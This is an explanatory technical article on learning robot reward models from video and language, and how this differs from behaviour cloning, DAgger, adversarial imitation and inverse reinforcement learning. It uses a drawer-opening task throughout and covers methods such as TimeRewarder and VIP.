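# Learning robot rewards from video and language, and how this differs from imitation learning

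## What a reward is and why robots need learned ones

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get a higher reward on later attempts. Researchers use RL to teach robots to walk and handle objects, but a practical difficulty is that someone or something has to produce the reward. Usually an engineer writes a formula for the task, or a person watches each attempt and scores it. A newer option is a reward model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written description of the task and returns a score. Robots can also learn from demonstrations. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's actions and needs no reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what the demonstrator did.

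The example throughout is a robot arm told to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this task in simulation and counts an attempt as a success when the middle drawer has come out by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt that pulls the upper drawer further out and leaves the middle one shut is a failure, although the motion looks much like that of a successful attempt.

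### The reinforcement learning loop

Several times a second, the arm's control program, called the policy, receives an observation (here a camera image and usually the arm's joint angles) and outputs an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres forward. A rollout is one recorded attempt, from the starting position until the arm stops or time runs out. A reward function assigns a number to each state in the rollout, or a single number to the whole rollout. The return is the sum of these numbers.

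During training, the robot runs the current policy for a batch of rollouts, the reward function scores them, and the learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. Somebody then closes the drawer, and the cycle repeats. The actions need some randomness, because otherwise an untrained policy would fail the same way every time and the algorithm would have no better attempts to compare with worse ones.

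Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the aim of all this as finding the policy π with the largest expected return:

V^π = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E means the average over many rollouts of π, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Suppose the only reward is a 1 when the drawer passes 54 mm, and γ is 0.99. If the drawer passes 54 mm at step 50, the rollout has a return of about 0.61. If it does so at step 100, the return is about 0.37. A policy that succeeds at step 50 in half of its attempts and fails in the rest has an expected return of about 0.30.

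The same average can start from the middle of an attempt. It is then called a value function, and it estimates the reward still to come from a given state under a given policy. A reward depends on what has happened in the scene, while a value also depends on which policy acts next. For example, once the gripper has closed on the handle of the middle drawer, the value is high for a policy that pulls well and low for one that tends to slip off, even though the camera image may be identical in both cases.

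The drawer affects this calculation only through the reward. If the formula rewarded opening any drawer, a policy that always opened the upper one would be a valid solution for the algorithm, even if the designers wanted a different one opened. Lee and colleagues therefore add a condition to their definition that designers must specify the reward so that the policy that maximises it also achieves what they wanted.

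### Why the score is hard to supply

A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise is easy to state, and *VE2VF* (2026) uses it to train robots on contact-heavy tasks. But an arm learning to open a drawer gets 0 for every rollout until it first succeeds, so touching the handle scores no better than waving in the air. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that this problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because successes become rare and a signal at the end does not show whether a particular movement advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work.

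Engineers therefore often write rewards that give credit for partial progress. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer*, from the ManiSkill package of simulated robot tasks, shows what such a formula needs for opening a cabinet drawer. While the drawer is shut, the reward is 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the handle. The reward is about 0.01 at half a metre, 0.54 at ten centimetres and 1 at the handle. Once the drawer moves even slightly, this part jumps to a constant 2, and a second part grows from 0 towards 2 as the drawer approaches the required opening. Halfway there, the total is 3. At the required opening, it reaches the maximum of 5.

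Someone chose each of these numbers, and the choices are not always consistent. The task description in the same file requires the drawer to be at least 90% open, but the code tests for 75%. The success test also requires the drawer to be almost still, but the reward reaches its maximum while the drawer is moving.

For real robots, the source of the formula's inputs matters more. The formula uses the exact position of the handle and the exact reading of the drawer's sliding joint, and the simulator has both because it placed the drawer there. The joint reading also comes specifically from the target drawer, so the robot gets no reward for opening if it pulls out a neighbouring one.

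A physical robot arm can calculate its gripper's position from its joint angles, but it has no such reading for a handle or a drawer. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a reward that is simple to program from a simulator's state becomes much harder to program in a room without special equipment, because camera images do not directly give the positions of objects. Laboratories had mostly added such equipment. The paper cites one experiment that used a motion-capture system and another that used a sensor attached to the door the robot had to open. The alternative is to write a vision system for the task, which is a separate project.

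Better vision software has made that project easier but hasn't eliminated it. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), the researchers rewarded a robot for moving its wrist camera so that a target object appeared large and near the top centre of the picture. To compute this reward, which covered only one kind of behaviour, they used a pretrained object detector, a segmentation model (which marks the pixels belonging to an object) and a colour filter for cases in which the detector found several candidates.

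The next task needs a new formula, because the drawer code doesn't help with stacking cubes or folding a towel. *VE2VF* describes hand-designed intermediate rewards as slow to build, specific to one task and infeasible to write one by one when a robot has many tasks. Large language models can write the code from a description, which saves labour. But *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) observes that most such methods still assume access to the state of the scene, so they don't solve the harder half of the problem, which is obtaining that state. A person who watches and marks every rollout avoids the problem, but has to be there for as long as the robot trains.

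### Reward models

A reward model replaces the formula with a trained network. In *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the reward model is a function R(o₁…oₜ, z) that estimates the reward at step t from the camera frames so far, o₁…oₜ, and a written instruction, z. A separate policy network, π(aₜ | oₜ, z), selects an action from the current image and the instruction. One can change the task by changing z, without editing the code.

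The earlier frames matter because one picture can be ambiguous. An image of the middle drawer pulled out by three centimetres could show an arm opening it or pushing it shut. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off: longer video gives stronger evidence, but a model that needs the full recording can score an attempt only after it ends.

The reward model RoboReward gives a whole attempt one grade from 1 to 5, so the learning algorithm has to work out, over many attempts, which actions led to that grade. ReWiND and Robometer score every frame, which can show that an attempt was going well until the gripper slipped.

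Most recent reward models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on text together with images or video, which it can compare or describe. Robometer, for instance, builds on a Qwen3-VL model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network in these models that passes the output of an image encoder into a large language model. Older and simpler reward models often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image or a text, so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the example of CLIP, a model that computes similar embeddings for the words "a photo of a cat" and a real photograph of a cat.

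### What "from video and language alone" means

The phrase "video and language" describes the data that trains the reward model. This data does not include recorded actions, the motor commands that produced the movement in the video. In Robometer's training data, for example, each record holds a series of frames, an instruction and sometimes a label for the progress reached by the end. A successful demonstration gets the label 1, and a failed attempt often has no label.

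Leaving out the actions makes much more data usable. A video of a person opening a kitchen drawer contains no gripper commands, so a method that has to copy those commands can't use it. A reward model can still learn from the video, and Robometer's data include human kitchen videos as well as recordings from 21 kinds of robot. However, the video doesn't show how a particular robot arm should move to get the same result.

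Even when the reward is learned from video and language, the robot has to find out by trying which movements earn it. During reinforcement learning, the arm acts, fails and retries, as in any other form of trial and error. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its robot starts with a random policy and gets no demonstrations. The only reward comes from scores that a model computes from the video and a goal in words, so the robot learns every movement through its own attempts.

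Other systems with the same kind of reward model rely on more help. Before ReWiND's policy practises a new task, it is trained on about five demonstrations, with the actions included, for each of 15 to 20 other tasks. During practice, a human supervisor tells the system when an attempt has succeeded and puts the objects back afterwards. Saying that a robot learned a task "from video and language" can therefore be misleading even if it accurately describes how the reward was learned, so it helps to check separately what the reward model and the policy were given.

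### What a reward model can be asked

The word "reward" covers outputs with different meanings. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, sorts them by the question that the output answers into four basic families and a fifth that combines them. The right-hand column below applies each question to an arm that has pulled the middle drawer out by 27 mm, half the required distance.

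| Family | Question | Possible answer for the half-open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Not done |
| Absolute Progress | How far along is it? | Most of the way, since the arm has already reached and gripped the handle |
| Relative | Which is better? | Better than an attempt that never reached the handle |
| Temporal Value | Which stage is it at, and how well is it going? | Pulling, with about two seconds to go |
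| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | Not done, but well advanced and better than the other attempt |

RoboReward's grade for a finished attempt belongs to the Outcome family, and ReWiND's score for each frame belongs to the Absolute Progress family. Robometer is a Hybrid because it estimates progress and the probability of success for each frame, and can also compare two videos to identify which one does the task better. The Temporal Value family includes the value function from the RL loop and estimates of the current stage or the time remaining.

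The families are easy to confuse because many of them produce a single number. A score of 0.7 might mean a 70% chance that the drawer is open, a drawer task that is 70% complete, or the return still expected under the current policy. Suppose the drawer slides shut after the arm has opened it. A progress score ought to drop, and a comparison of the two moments ought to favour the earlier one. The expected return may hardly change if the policy usually recovers and opens the drawer again. Progress also differs from time remaining, because a slow arm and a fast arm can have their drawers at the same point while the slow one needs more seconds to finish.

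How accurate a reward must be depends on how it is used. Picking the best of ten recorded attempts only requires ranking them correctly, so it does no harm if all ten scores are too high. RL needs a more accurate reward because training keeps changing the policy to increase it, which can lead to attempts unlike any in the reward model's training data.

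## How learning a reward differs from copying a demonstrator

A team can teach the arm to open the middle drawer without a reward, by demonstrating the task. An operator steers the arm by remote control to open the drawer fifty times, recording the camera image and motor command at every step. Behaviour cloning then trains a policy to output the operator's command for each image. Alternatively, the team could train a reward model on videos of people and robots opening drawers, and let the arm practise until its attempts score well. With this method, the arm finds its own movements instead of copying the operator's. Psychologists draw a similar line between imitation, which copies another's movements, and emulation, which reproduces the result by whatever movements work.

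Many methods fall between these two, and some of them copy a demonstrator from video that contains no commands at all.

### Behaviour cloning

Cloning is ordinary supervised learning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of how robots learn, writes its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a | h, g) ]

Here θ stands for the policy network's parameters, h for the recent observations, g for the task and a for the action the demonstrator took. E is the average over the recorded steps. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that step is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

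Motor commands are continuous, so in practice the policy outputs a probability density. If the density is a bell curve of fixed width, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the squared distance between the policy's command and the operator's. This can fail when the operator does the task in more than one way. If half of the demonstrations bring the gripper to the handle from above and half from below, the average path runs straight into the handle. Newer policies can represent several options. *Physical AI* cites an insertion task with a tolerance of 1 mm, on which a policy trained with squared error succeeded 6.7% of the time. A policy that learned a score for each possible action, and then searched for the best one, succeeded 83.3% of the time.

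The loss also doesn't measure what happens to the drawer. A 5 mm error in a command adds the same amount to the loss in mid-air, where it hardly matters, as at the handle, where it may make the gripper miss. This is one reason why a low loss is a poor guide to success, a finding *Physical AI* reports from a comparison of six learning algorithms on eight manipulation tasks.

### Why errors compound

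Suppose the cloned policy lets the gripper drift a centimetre to the left of the handle. The operator never did this, so no demonstration includes the resulting image. The policy's next command is therefore unreliable and may move the gripper further away. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the states in the training data and those the policy reaches.

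Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad the result can be. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it stays in the states where ε applies. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error probability at that step.
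2. After the mistake, the policy may be in states that no demonstration covers. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them.
3. A first mistake at step t therefore adds at most T × εₜ to the expected cost. The sum of εₜ over all steps is Tε, so the total is at most T × Tε.

This gives J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, where J is the expected total cost, π is the cloned policy and π* is the demonstrator's.

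If a policy has an independent 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The bound is then 100 failed steps, which is every step in the run, so it rules nothing out. A smaller error rate better shows how time off course grows with task length. At 0.1% per step, a policy that never recovers from a mistake spends about 5 of 100 steps off course on average. If the task is twice as long, it spends about 19 of 200 steps off course, nearly four times as many.

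A policy that gets back on course quickly does much better. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound of uTε for the extra cost, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If u stays small, this bound grows only in proportion to T. However, ε is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, which ordinary demonstrations don't cover. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing data. It runs the policy, has the expert label each state the policy reached with the correct action, adds these labels to the training set and trains again. For the drawer, somebody has to supply the right motor command for a gripper hanging a centimetre to the left of the handle, and for many other such states.

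*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can avoid the quadratic growth. If the expert is deterministic, and the policy network can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same parameters at every step, the shortfall grows at most linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward also has a fixed limit, such as a single 1 for an open drawer, the shortfall doesn't grow with length. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this.

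But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that such guarantees hold only if the policy matches the expert's actions exactly most of the time. A policy can do this with moves in a board game, but its motor commands are nearly always slightly off. They construct problems with continuous actions in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances in these systems die out by themselves. The result applies to smooth policies (similar observations lead to similar commands) whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the state.

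Their proof leaves open several ways to avoid exponential error growth, and robot builders already used some of them. One is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a sequence of commands and the robot carries them all out before taking a new observation. Another is to collect demonstrations that cover a wider range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that each can prevent this growth, under different conditions.

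Why chunking works so well is less clear. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies in simulation on an endless stream of new scripted demonstrations, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Policies that chose one command at a time failed almost completely, while policies that chose 25 at a time, covering half a second, worked. A policy that still chose a command at every step, but used an observation between 0 and 9 steps old, also did well, though less well than chunking. The usual explanation for chunking, that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for error, does not account for this result. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proposes that an older observation helps because it contains less accumulated error and so looks more like the training data.

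Demonstrators also follow plans that a single observation doesn't reveal. When Park and Levine made the script choose a new plan at every step, the gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but didn't close. Compounding error is therefore a real weakness of cloning, which chunking reduces without any reward, but it probably isn't the only cause of the failures people attribute to it.

### Judging the result

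With a reward model, the arm produces its own training data. The difference from cloning shows up in the direction in which each method changes the policy's parameters:

- Cloning: E over demonstrations of Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)
- Reinforcement learning: E over rollouts of R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

The symbol ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) is the change in parameters that makes action aₜ more likely after observation oₜ, and R(τ) is the return of the whole rollout. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* derives the second formula, used in an early algorithm called REINFORCE. Both formulas make recorded actions more likely, but cloning uses the operator's actions and weights them all equally, while RL uses the arm's own actions and weights each in proportion to its rollout's return. If the reward is 1 for an open drawer and 0 otherwise, RL in effect clones the arm's successful attempts.

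Because the arm learns from its own attempts, it can find movements that nobody showed it, such as hooking one finger behind the handle even if the operator always gripped it. It can also outperform the demonstrator. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a robot that had to push a cube into a goal. With a cloned policy, the robot reached the cube but stopped pushing too early because the demonstrations were imperfect. When trained by RL, it pushed the cube all the way in. It also backed away and turned to look for the cube when the cube was out of view. Maximising a reward can add these abilities whether or not the reward is learned.

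Learning a reward differs more from copying a demonstrator when the robot and the demonstrator have different bodies. A person opens a drawer with four fingers and a turn of the wrist, which a two-fingered gripper can't repeat. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that the expert's best policy may not be the best one for a robot with different abilities. But "the middle drawer is out by 54 mm" describes the same result for both. A reward model still has to recognise that result when the image shows a gripper instead of a hand. The survey of progress rewards by Zhang and colleagues describes such transfer as attractive but difficult, because bodies also differ in how they touch objects, where their cameras sit and how they carry out a task.

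The price is practice time and wear on the robot, and the policy may learn to exploit errors in the score (reward hacking).

### Copying from video without actions

Action-free video can be used for imitation as well as for reward learning. Several methods use it to copy the demonstrator, which is called imitation from observation.

The most direct method fills in the missing actions. The team records its arm making many movements, together with the commands. It then trains an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates the command that led from one video frame to the next. The team uses this network to label a large collection of videos with commands, then applies behaviour cloning as usual. *Physical AI* describes how VPT did this for the computer game Minecraft, using some labelled play to infer the key presses and mouse movements in a much larger set of videos. DreamGen applied the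 idea to videos of a robot that a video model had generated. Its only recordings with real commands showed one pick-and-place task, but a humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours from the labelled videos.

An inverse dynamics model works best on the drawer videos if they show the same kind of arm it was trained on. A model trained on a gripper has no correct output for a human hand. Some commands also barely change the image. For example, an arm pulling gently on a stuck drawer looks much like one pulling hard.

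Learning with latent actions does not at first require a demonstrator whose body matches the robot's. One network compresses the change between two video frames into one of a small set of codes, and a second learns to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The codes therefore come to represent kinds of movement, such as "hand moves towards the cabinet", without anyone labelling them. A policy learns to predict the codes from video, then learns from a smaller set of robot recordings which motor commands each code corresponds to. According to *Physical AI*, one such system, LAPA, does worse than policies trained on true actions in fine-grained tasks such as grasping. A code that covers "hand closes on handle" for many hands and grippers probably omits differences of a few millimetres that determine whether a particular gripper holds on.

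Adversarial imitation uses trials and a kind of reward, but the reward measures how closely the robot's behaviour resembles the demonstrator's. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. A classifier estimates the probability D that an observation and action came from the demonstrator rather than the robot. The robot practises with the reward −log(1 − D), which is 0.11 when D is 10% and 0.69 when D is 50%. The classifier then trains on the robot's new attempts, and the two keep alternating. Because the robot acts during training, it learns what to do after a mistake, which plain cloning can't teach it.

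The observation-only version, GAIfO, gives the classifier two successive observations instead of an observation and an action, so it can use video without recorded actions. But if the video shows a human hand, the classifier can identify the robot from its gripper alone, and the reward stays low whatever happens to the drawer.

Both versions also discourage improvement, since a faster way of opening the drawer looks less like the demonstrator's. Once the robot copies the demonstrator perfectly, the classifier can only output 50% for every state, so the final reward is the same everywhere and can't train another robot. VIPER also rewards resemblance to example videos, but its reward comes from a video prediction model that stays fixed while the robot practises.

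### Inferring the demonstrator's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make the demonstrator's behaviour the best choice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no example to follow at junctions the expert never visited. If the robot instead infers that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan new routes.

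In the textbook's version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ. For the drawer, the features might be how far each drawer is open and how hard the gripper pulls. The return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to collect. If the demonstrator π* is optimal, the true weights satisfy

w·μ(π*) ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π

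Unfortunately, w = 0 satisfies this too. With a reward of zero everywhere, every behaviour is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Any other constant reward has the same effect if all attempts last equally long. Doubling all the weights also leaves the same behaviours optimal.

Constant rewards are easy to exclude, but some plausible ones are not. Suppose the upper drawer was partly open in every demonstration, as it is in the CriticHack task. The demonstrations then fit "open the middle drawer" and "open the highest drawer that is shut" equally well. The two rewards differ only when somebody closes the upper drawer, and then the second one sends the arm to the upper drawer instead of the middle one.

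Algorithms need an extra rule to choose among the candidates. Maximum-margin methods choose the weights under which the demonstrator beats the alternatives by the widest gap. Maximum-entropy methods choose the reward that assumes the least beyond what the demonstrations support. Apprenticeship learning avoids the choice by looking for a policy whose feature totals are within a small distance δ of the demonstrator's. If the weight vector has length at most 1, then

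|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π*)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(π*)‖ ≤ δ

so the robot does almost as well as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are. The guarantee covers only the features on the list, and it promises a match with the demonstrator, not an improvement.

Most of these algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and retraining the policy, so they need many trials or a simulator. Some versions work without the demonstrator's actions, and *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) concerns one of them.

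Reward models such as RoboReward and Robometer train on instructions and failed attempts as well as demonstrations, which reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. A model can learn that "middle drawer" does not mean "the highest drawer that is shut" only if its training videos include cases in which these are different drawers.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Data needed | What it learns | Robot trials | Can it exceed the demonstrator? | Typical failure |
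|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations with actions | Policy | None | Rarely | Drifts into states no demonstration covers |
| DAgger | The same, plus expert actions for states the robot reaches | Policy | Some | Rarely | Expert can't label enough states |
| Inverse dynamics, then cloning | Action-free video and some recordings with actions | Action labeller, then policy | None after the recordings | Rarely | Wrong labels, above all for another body |
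| Latent actions | Action-free video and a few robot recordings with actions | Movement codes, then policy | None after the recordings | Rarely | Loses fine detail, as in grasping |
| GAIL | Demonstrations with actions | Classifier and policy together | Many | Little, as the reward is resemblance | Classifier relies on irrelevant differences |
| GAIfO | Action-free demonstrations | Classifier and policy together | Many | Little, for the same reason | Robot's looks give it away |
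| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, sometimes without actions | Reward function and policy | Usually many | Yes, if the reward captures the goal | Infers a wrong reward that fits equally well |
| Reward model with RL | Action-free video with task descriptions, often labels | Reward model, then policy | Many | Yes | Policy exploits false positives |

### When a learned reward beats imitation on the same data

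A reward model learned from demonstrations can't contain more information than the demonstrations do, yet training one and then running RL often works better than fitting the policy to the data directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare explanations for this and find most support for the idea that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. The data may be enough to learn a simple reward model, and RL then has to search only among policies that score well under it. Their work is about fine-tuning large general-purpose models, but the same reasoning applies to the drawer task, where recognising that the middle drawer is open is simpler than working out a hundred motor commands that open it. The advantage should shrink for a task such as tightening a screw to the right torque, which is hard to judge from a picture.

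The closest test on robot tasks is SAILOR. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and Kim, 2025) combines a reward model with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The robot searches predicted futures for actions that lead back to the expert's outcome after a mistake. On a dozen visual manipulation tasks, SAILOR did better than diffusion policies (which produce actions by removing noise from random numbers step by step) cloned from the same demonstrations. Giving the cloned policies 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations didn't close the gap. This is good evidence that more copying can't always replace judging outcomes, although the gain comes from the reward model, the world model and the search together.

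*Physical AI* reports an even larger gain for HIL-SERL, which starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and gets its reward from a trained success classifier. HIL-SERL's mean success rate was 100%, compared with 49.7% for the imitation baseline. But people also corrected the robot during practice, and those corrections are additional demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the corrections.

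In some cases, a reward clearly doesn't help. The exponential lower bound from Simchowitz and colleagues applies to every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning and offline RL (RL on a fixed set of recordings). Turning demonstrations into a reward and then maximising it on those same recordings therefore doesn't avoid compounding error. New trials can help avoid it, as can knowledge of how the system responds to actions, because both show what happens after a mistake. In *Physical AI*'s comparison of six algorithms, learning from human demonstrations also solved some tasks that the RL methods could not. Many systems therefore start from imitation and use a reward to improve on it.

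A learned reward may be inaccurate even if it produces a better policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how the robot explores, how its policy network works and how people reset the scene. For example, if an arm usually failed to open a drawer because it never reached the handle, it might succeed more often after training on a reward that mostly tracks motion towards the cabinet.

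## A reward from video alone: TimeRewarder and VIPER

TimeRewarder and VIPER can learn a reward from expert videos alone, such as a hundred videos of an arm opening the middle drawer. They don't need motor commands, progress labels or failed attempts. TimeRewarder uses the order of the frames, because later frames of a well-performed task usually show more of it completed. VIPER uses a model trained to predict expert video, which should give a higher probability to the frames of a competent attempt than to those of an aimless one. Neither method takes a written instruction, so the designers specify the task by choosing the videos.

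### Learning the time between two frames

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network to estimate how much time separates two frames of the same video. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Pick two frames, u and v, from an expert video of T frames. Either may come first.
2. Compute the target d = (v − u)/(T − 1), which lies between −1 and 1.
3. Have the network estimate d from the two images alone.
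4. Adjust the network to bring its estimate closer to the target.

In a video of 101 frames, the pair (20, 60) has a target of 0.4, the pair (60, 20) has a target of −0.4, and two neighbouring frames have a target of 0.01 or −0.01, depending on their order. The reversed pairs serve as examples of failure. None of the videos show a drawer sliding shut, but a drawer opening looks much the same when played backwards, and the network learns to give that reversed motion a negative number.

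The reward will depend on neighbouring frames, so training concentrates on short gaps, sampling a gap of one frame ten times as often as a gap of ten. The network also spreads its estimate over 20 bins between −1 and 1 instead of giving a single number. If two neighbouring bins stand for −0.05 and 0.05, a target of 0.01 puts 40% of the weight on the lower bin and 60% on the upper one. When Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with a single number, success fell sharply on tasks with a long approach and a short decisive movement, such as lifting a ball.

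The network then stays fixed while the robot practises. After each action, the robot receives a reward equal to the network's estimate for the images before and after that action. Moving the gripper towards the handle at the expert's pace might give a reward of 0.01, and pushing the drawer back might give −0.01.

### Paying for change instead of level

TimeRewarder rewards the robot for the progress it makes at each step, not for the total progress so far. Suppose instead that a robot opening a drawer received its progress level, between 0 and 1, as the reward at every step, and that the attempt ended when the drawer was open. An arm that finished in ten steps of 0.1 would receive 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. An arm that reached 0.8 and held the drawer there for 100 steps would receive 80 during the hold, or about 51 with a discount factor of 0.99, so RL would favour the arm that never finishes.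 Letting the attempt continue after success would help, because the robot would then receive 1 per step for an open drawer and 0.8 for a nearly open one.

Paying for the change in level removes the problem. If p₀, p₁ and so on are the levels at successive steps, the total is

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p₀

Adding up the rewards cancels the intermediate progress levels, leaving the final level minus the starting level. A robot that starts at 0 and finishes the task earns 1, however many steps it takes. If it stops at 0.8, it earns 0.8, and waiting there adds nothing. Pushing the drawer in from 0.8 to 0.6 and pulling it back out to 0.8 earns −0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

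Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the general form of this idea, potential-based reward shaping, in 1999. Let Φ(s) be any score for states, which they called a potential. At each step from state s to state s′, the designer adds an extra payment to the task's own reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.091 to the reward, and staying at 0.8 subtracts 0.008. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero once an attempt has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on the starting state and not on the policy's actions, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best, though they can make it easier to find.

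That guarantee applies to rewards added to a correct reward. When the only reward comes from a learned progress score, rewarding changes in that score stops a policy from gaining reward by waiting or looping, but it doesn't correct a mistaken score, such as a 1 for opening the upper drawer.

### Do TimeRewarder's estimates add up?

The intermediate terms cancel only if the estimates are additive, meaning that the estimate from frame a to frame c equals the estimate from a to b plus the estimate from b to c. The training targets have this property, but the network's estimates may not. They always would if the network scored each image separately and subtracted the scores. TimeRewarder instead encodes the two images, joins the results and converts them into probabilities over the 20 bins, a step that isn't additive. Its rewards therefore only approximately add up to the end minus the start.

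Small errors matter because the robot's total reward adds up hundreds of these estimates. If the network overestimates every advance by 0.002, an arm gains an extra 0.4 over 200 steps, which is 40% of the reward for a whole task. Any small positive bias on nearly identical images would also reward the arm for standing still. The reversed pairs should push those estimates towards zero, but training never pairs a frame with itself, since the shortest gap is one frame. The survey of progress rewards by Zhang and colleagues describes this build-up of errors as a general risk of inferring progress from chains of pairwise comparisons.

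Liu and colleagues tested whether progress estimates followed frame order on expert videos outside the training set, and TimeRewarder did better than the two methods they compared it with. But Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time would pass this test.

### Earlier rewards from frame order

*Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) trained a network to turn each video frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that frames close together in time get similar embeddings and frames far apart get different ones. A robot can then earn reward by keeping the embedding of its current frame close to that of the matching frame in a demonstration. In *Rank2Reward*, Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) note two drawbacks: the robot has to keep pace with the demonstration, and the distance between two embeddings doesn't show which frame is nearer the goal.

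Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, addressed the second drawback. Their method, VIP, learns from videos of people doing everyday tasks. To specify a robot task, a user supplies a goal image, such as a photograph of the open drawer. VIP trains its embedding so that the distance to the goal image acts as a value function. The reasoning runs as follows:

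1. Treat the last frame of a clip, g, as the goal the person was trying to reach. Each frame before it has a reward of −1, and the goal has a reward of 0.
2. A frame with n steps to go then has the value −(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), or −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is about −9.6 at 10 steps and −39.5 at 50. The value is therefore a count of the remaining steps, with a minus sign, in which later steps count for less.
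3. Two neighbouring frames, o and then o′, must satisfy V(o) = −1 + γV(o′). No action appears in this equation, so video is enough to fit it.
4. VIP defines V(o) as −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, where φ is the embedding and the bars mean distance. Fitting the value function therefore means arranging the embeddings so that ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ = 1 + γ‖φ(o′) − φ(g)‖ along each clip. The distance to the goal then grows with the number of steps left.

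Ma and colleagues derive their training objective more formally, starting from a search for the best human policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour. They convert this into an equivalent search over value functions, in which the unrecorded actions no longer appear. Liu and colleagues later found a flaw in the objective that VIP's released code uses, because multiplying all the distances by the same factor can lower the loss without limit. They found that when VIP did learn useful embeddings in practice, the distances were roughly the right values multiplied by a constant, which still puts the frames in the right order.

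VIP rewards each step by how much it reduces the distance to the goal. Because every frame has its own distance to the goal, these rewards add up exactly to the total reduction, unlike TimeRewarder's. Ma and colleagues used them to improve behaviour cloning on a real arm, with about 20 demonstrations per task, by giving more weight to steps with larger rewards. The arm closed a drawer in all 10 trials, compared with 5 when every step had equal weight, and folded a towel in 9 trials instead of 2.

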